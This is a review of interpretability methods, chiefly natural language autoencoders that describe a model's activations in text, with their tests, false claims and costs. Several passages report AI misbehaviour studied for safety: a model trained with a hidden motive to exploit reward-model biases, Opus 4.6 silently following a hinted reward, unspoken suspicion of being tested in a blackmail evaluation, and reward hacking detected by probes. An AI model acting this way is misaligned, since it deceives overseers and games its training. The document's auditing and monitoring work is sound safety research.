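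*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) adds a step that revises the labels. One language model first describes a neuron broadly, keeping every plausible pattern, and another splits the description into single conditions. Similar conditions are then grouped, and a third model rewrites each group's label about five times, using the scores of its earlier attempts. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

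Revision raised the score by about 0.05 to 0.10 in all 12 combinations of model and layer. In layer 9 of Gemma 2 2B, for example, the score rose from 0.54 to 0.62. The main comparison is with the same method without revision, so it shows that feedback improves labels, but it doesn't show that several labels are better than one.

Neurons averaged 4.5 to 5.5 meanings each in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. Cammarata's audits of a larger Qwen model found one main function for most poles. The models and the units counted differ, but the counts also depend a lot on how finely a method divides what it finds. A method that starts by keeping every plausible pattern will tend to end with more meanings.

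A list of concepts is a disjunction, so it has the same weakness as "coffee or coffins". Adding the conditions under which each concept applies would make the list more useful.

### Conditions based on strength and on use

The simplest condition is how strongly a feature is active. NeuronLens assigns different concepts to different ranges of one neuron's activation. For example, a label might be "coffee between 1 and 3, coffins between 6 and 8". A reader could apply this label without looking at the surrounding text, but it would help little if the two ranges overlapped.

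A network can use such ranges. For example, a later neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(f - 5)$ is active for the coffins but not the coffee. Unless the network contains something like this, the ranges describe only the data. A label with a range suits the Arabic feature of Bricken and colleagues, because its strong activations are almost all on Arabic script. But activation strength can also vary while the concept stays the same, as in partial absorption.

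Tigges and colleagues use a condition closer to what contextualists have in mind. They identify the subcircuit, or small group of connected components, that a neuron takes part in on each occasion, and sort the occasions into groups called modes. A neuron with several modes does different jobs in different circumstances. The blogger testingthewaters summarises the result in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) by saying that most neurons have only one pairing of a context with a reason for firing.

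That result supports using short labels, at least for strong activations. According to testingthewaters, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations increased the model's loss by only 2.9%, so labels that cover the strongest 8% would describe most of what matters for prediction. However, the neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes, and someone who knew only its main label would misread it in those cases. "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado", so shared spelling may explain this second mode too.

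Conditions can also become too numerous to write down, as they do when researchers read a feature's attention effects from the weights.

### Reading a whole activation

Other methods describe the whole activation at one token without interpreting each feature. The simplest of these methods use a fixed calculation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two versions of the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts in an activation as a list of tokens. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a small change in one vector affects another. In a deep network, it varies with the text for the same reasons that a feature's effects do. The lens averages Jacobians over many token positions to get one matrix per layer.

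The newer version, the J++ lens, sorts activations into clusters and computes a Jacobian for each. It then combines the Jacobians, again into a single matrix per layer, using learned weights that in practice mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the earlier version. This mildly supports invariantism, because one fixed rule gives useful readings in many contexts. But each reading is a list of words that doesn't show how they are related.

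Researchers can train a language model to describe activations in sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes two kinds of these models. An activation oracle answers questions about an activation, such as what language the text is in, and learns from examples with known answers. For instance, if a conversation begins with a request for a paradox about quantum mechanics, researchers know that later activations should contain something about that request. A natural language autoencoder learns by turning activations into text and back again, so it needs no questions or known answers.

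Both differ from the SAEVerbalizer of Meng and colleagues, which gives a feature's direction one description for every context. If "bug" produces different activations in an insect text and a software text, an activation reader can describe each activation differently without anyone having to decide whether a feature has changed meaning.

### How a natural language autoencoder learns

The autoencoder consists of two language models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the model under study. The researchers prompt the verbalizer to describe a vector. They include a special token in the prompt and replace that token's vector with the activation they want to read. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages without access to the text that produced the activation.

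The reconstructor receives only this description and tries to recover the activation. It is cut off after the layer the activation came from, and a learned linear map turns its own activation at the last token into an estimate. If $h$ is the original activation, $z$ the description and $R(z)$ the estimate, training minimises the average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert_2^2$$

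Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert_2^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70.

At first, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation from a late layer in place of a word. The researchers therefore begin with supervised training. They cut texts off at random points and prompt Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model would have to take into account to predict the next word. One text about Korean history stopped in the middle of the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". Claude's summary mentioned the unfinished name, the formal style of a chronicle and the account of court politics.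 The verbalizer learns to produce such summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries. At this stage, the fraction of variance explained is about 0.3 to 0.4.

The verbalizer is then trained with reinforcement learning. It writes descriptions of an activation and receives a higher reward the closer the reconstructor's estimate comes to the original. The reconstructor is trained on the same descriptions to improve its estimates. A penalty limits how far the verbalizer moves from its earlier way of writing. By the end of training, the fraction reaches 0.6 to 0.8.

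The reward does not require a description to be true or even readable. In early runs without the supervised stage, some verbalizers produced garbled text while the reconstructions improved. The finished descriptions still have the style of Claude's summaries. These summaries are one model's guesses about another, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they introduce unknown biases.

### Checking the descriptions

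A good reconstruction could come from a private code between the two models. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. Five tests with known answers also showed that the descriptions became more informative during training, though some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% on one test.

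Another check is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and at the line break the verbalizer described a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then steered the model with the difference between the two results, $\Delta$:

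$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$ and above, the model no longer ended the couplet with "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". This is evidence that the description had identified something the model uses. But the added vector was at least half as long as the activation, and the steering worked only about half the time. When the researchers instead replaced the activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme.

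A second experiment shows that such edits do more than promote the words in them. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would be rewarded, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common than a random vector did, although the edit added no request for odd numbers. However, the behaviour itself was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

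Descriptions can also lead to discoveries that researchers confirm in other ways. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language.

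In an audit of a model with a hidden motive, descriptions of activations were more useful than feature labels. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. An AI agent had to find out why the model behaved oddly. Sparse autoencoder features pointed to individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but didn't reliably help the agent find their common cause. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find it without access to the training data. But the autoencoder's verbalizer, which writes the descriptions, had started as a copy of the audited model, so it already had the relevant knowledge in its weights and may not have read all of it from the activations.

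### Invented details and copied text

Descriptions regularly contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check claims in the descriptions against the original texts. Claims about general themes were correct more often than claims about names or quotations, and most of the false claims were still related to the text's subject.

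The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. On average, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, as one might expect, since a false detail shouldn't help to recover the activation. But the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. Repetition is a more practical guide, because claims that also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes and don't rely on single details.

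These checks work for claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the text itself. Researchers most want claims about what the model is planning or suspects, and they can't check those by reading the text. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it could infer something from an activation that the model under study never inferred. For example, if an activation represents "recipe", "Italian" and "coffee", the verbalizer might write "tiramisu". That may be a good guess about the text even if nothing in the activation represents tiramisu.

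The opposite danger is that the verbalizer merely copies the prompt. Copying would allow a good reconstruction without explaining anything, and the descriptions do sometimes quote whole sentences. They can't copy the full training texts, which were longer than the descriptions' limit of about 500 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that copying could become more common with further training.

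Activation oracles have similar faults. Some oracles first trained to reproduce the preceding tokens still did so when asked a question. Small changes in a question's wording moved scores by up to 10%. When asked about an exchange on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up an explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers find such made-up answers harder to recognise than the verbalizer's, because a question suggests what a plausible answer would look like.

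Anthropic nevertheless considers translation promising. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that its interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. Lindsey considers translating internal activity into text tractable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

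### What labels and descriptions cost

Writing a permanent label takes far more computation than using it. Paulo and colleagues gave their labelling model 1,280 tokens of excerpts per feature, which comes to about 168 million tokens for a dictionary of 131,000 features, not counting scoring. Once the labels are written, checking whether a feature is active takes one weighted sum, and its label can be looked up as often as needed.

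A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes. A text of 10,000 tokens would therefore need 5 million tokens of description, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer texts impractical to cover in full. Describing about 335,000 activations would produce as many tokens as there are in the examples for the whole dictionary, and writing tokens usually costs more than reading them. Training also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

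Labels and verbalizer descriptions also differ in how they have to be checked. Researchers can measure a label's accuracy once and rely on the result for millions of inputs. They can also measure how often a verbalizer is right, but its next description may contain a new fabrication, so anyone who depends on a particular claim has to check it.

A permanent label saves work only in the contexts where it holds. As Karne's labels showed, a test on English news is weak evidence about Cyrillic text, so researchers need to test a label again on each new kind of input. If invariantism is true, they can label each feature only once, but they will have to repeat most of the work if labels hold only under many conditions.

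Generating descriptions takes so much compute that researchers often describe only a sample of tokens, which can miss relevant ones. To detect whether Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described 50 random tokens from each response. On 7 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions showed suspicion in more than 5% of responses, although the model never mentioned any. But in a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the descriptions showed suspicion less often than the model's own words did. The model expressed its suspicion in a small part of a long response, and the sample usually missed that part.

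### When an approximate label is enough

An approximate label is good enough for screening large amounts of text if somebody has measured its errors on similar text. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes efficient enough to detect reward hacking in real time. A model is reward hacking when it earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The label "reward hacking" can be wrong for some of what these probes flag, as long as it is right often enough to make the flagged cases worth investigating and the probes don't miss too many real cases.

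Describing activations takes a lot of compute, so researchers can also use a probe, which takes little, to choose which responses to describe. Suppose 100 of a million responses involve cheating, and a probe flags 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It flags about 1,090 responses in total. Describing 50 activations from each takes about 27 million tokens, compared with 25 billion for all one million responses. Researchers can then investigate the most suspicious cases with ablation or a search of the training data.

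Rough labels are also adequate for finding features to study, since a wrong label wastes some time but doesn't have to affect the conclusion. They can be used to compare two large sets of texts if they fail about equally often in both, but failure rates can easily differ. For example, if a feature labeled "mice" misses Serbian sentences about mice, a Serbian collection would appear to mention mice less often than its English translation.

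An approximate label isn't enough to explain why a model gave a particular answer, because that answer may be one of the exceptions. Researchers also can't safely infer that a concept is absent because its feature is inactive. The "starts with S" feature, for example, was inactive on "short". Researchers who want to steer a model with a feature also need to test its effect in the contexts where they plan to use it. A description of the activation can suggest what to look for in these cases, but a claim about the model's reasoning needs support from an intervention or other independent evidence.
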